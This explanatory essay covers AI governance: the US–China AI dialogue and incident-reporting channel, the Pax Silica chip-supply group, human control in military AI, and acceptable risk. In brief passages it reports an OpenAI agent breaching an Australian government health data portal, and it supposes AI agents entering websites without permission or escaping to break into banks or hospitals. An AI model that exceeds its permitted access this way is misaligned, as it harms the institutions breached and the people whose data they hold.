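The US–China AI talks began as part of a wider negotiation between Presidents Trump and Xi. They agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a dialogue on AI between their governments, and announced it in Washington in September along with a channel for reporting AI incidents. The same summit produced an arrangement to reduce tariffs on $30 billion of trade.

ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the slightly different texts that the two governments published. The White House called the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence". China's State Council called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". China didn't adopt the American wording in its official text, though its foreign ministry said it respected that wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

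Specialists normally use "super intelligence" to mean a hypothetical system that far surpasses people, so the American text, read literally, would create a channel for incidents involving systems that don't exist yet. The difference in wording may be harmless, since the White House uses the term to mean AI in general.

The incident channel also needs a definition of an incident. Paul Triolo, an American consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger would be an AI agent getting into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's trigger would require officials to report many harmless break-ins that they could leave unreported under Chan's.

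Triolo also pointed out that each country would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents. An official in Washington can't warn Beijing about something a Californian company hasn't disclosed. The arrangement also covers only two countries. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached one of its government health data portals, and nothing in the published agreement would require the United States to tell Australia about such a case.

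The two texts promised another exchange in or by November. Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November but left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the AI dialogue by early December. The presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

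There is no public sign that the International AI Safety Report or the UN panel's work shaped the dialogue. The UN panel published its brief on the Hugging Face breach four days before the announcement, but the two presidents had agreed on talks in May, before the breach. The reports could still help in the next stage. Sam Bresnick, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks the easiest first step is for each country to explain how it sees the risks. The two governments could start from a list of risks that scientists from both countries helped to write, and mark where they disagree.

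### Pax Silica and the same facts put to another use

Pax Silica is a US-led group that aims to secure the supply of computer chips, AI equipment and rare earths. The State Department launched it in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration. Ten new partners, including the EU, Germany and the Netherlands, joined at a second summit in June 2026, bringing the total to 24. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement, according to Tanner and colleagues.

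The UN panel and Pax Silica, an American initiative, deal with many of the same facts. The panel identified three steps in the supply chain at which a single company has at least 80% of the world market. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the chips, and Nvidia designs them. The panel treats this concentration as a problem, especially for countries that have to buy from these companies. For the United States, it is also an advantage worth protecting, and the Netherlands and Taiwan now both support Pax Silica.

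The panel published its findings five days after the June summit, so they can't have influenced it. An earlier report would probably have made little difference. The governments involved already knew where the chips came from, and a clear account of the supply chain can help a government build an exclusive group just as well as it can help others argue for wider access.

The group's practical work is in trade. The State Department has offered $1 million to $50 million for each of three projects under the initiative. It wants a system to certify where chips, AI equipment and critical minerals come from, so that customs officers can clear them faster. Panama's ports and customs authorities will try it first. If the system works, it might also make diverted chips easier to trace, which a verified bargain with China would require, among other things.

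### Military AI

Governments have kept military AI out of the UN panel's reports, so the panel's members can't assess the uses that worry rival armies most. Researchers could measure how often a targeting system mistakes a civilian for a soldier, or how well a tired officer notices such a mistake. But armies keep such results secret, because an enemy could use them to find weaknesses.

Trump and Xi bargained over the subject instead. According to Bessent, they agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. But AsiaOne quotes him saying at one point that the agreement covered "any military decisions" and at another that it covered only "major" military actions and operations. A drone that chose a single target by itself would break the first version but perhaps not the second. The Chinese account in Global Times reports Xi saying that AI must always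 remain under human control, but doesn't mention a military agreement.

"Involved" is also a weak word. An officer who approves 100 targets in ten minutes is involved in every decision, but has an average of six seconds for each. Experiments could show how much time people need to catch errors, and the two governments could use the results to write a better rule. They would still have to settle a moral question. Some people think a machine should never decide to kill someone, even if it makes fewer mistakes than a soldier. Others think it would be wrong to insist on a human decision if more civilians would die as a result. Better data on error rates would help each group see the consequences of its principle, but wouldn't refute either principle.

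American policy also shows that a finding about risk may have little effect in this area. According to Tanner and colleagues, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the government to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how it uses their products. A company that repeatedly refused a military use because its own tests showed that the model was unreliable could lose its contract, even if its evidence was good.

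### How much risk is acceptable

Suppose every expert agreed that a new AI model had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster in its first year and would probably speed up the search for new antibiotics. One government might allow the model and another might ban it without either making a scientific mistake. People accept far more danger from cars than from aircraft, and accident statistics alone can't prove them wrong.

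Trump told other leaders at the Shenzhen summit that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements, and that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to The Daily Jagran. A scientific panel could use evidence of harm to dispute the first claim, but his opposition to such regulation depends on how much danger he will accept in exchange for growth, and on who he thinks should decide.

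The gains and the dangers also fall on different people. The country where a developer is based gets jobs and tax revenue from its models, while an agent that escapes may break into a bank or a hospital in another country. Scientists can estimate how likely that is and who would be hurt, but it is a political question whether the people at risk should have a veto, compensation or nothing.

In practice, AI companies make many of these choices themselves. The United Nations panel reports that leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed certain levels of risk, but that each sets its own levels and nobody outside verifies them. Independent evaluators could check whether a company has kept to its limit, but it is up to the public and its governments to decide whether that limit was low enough.
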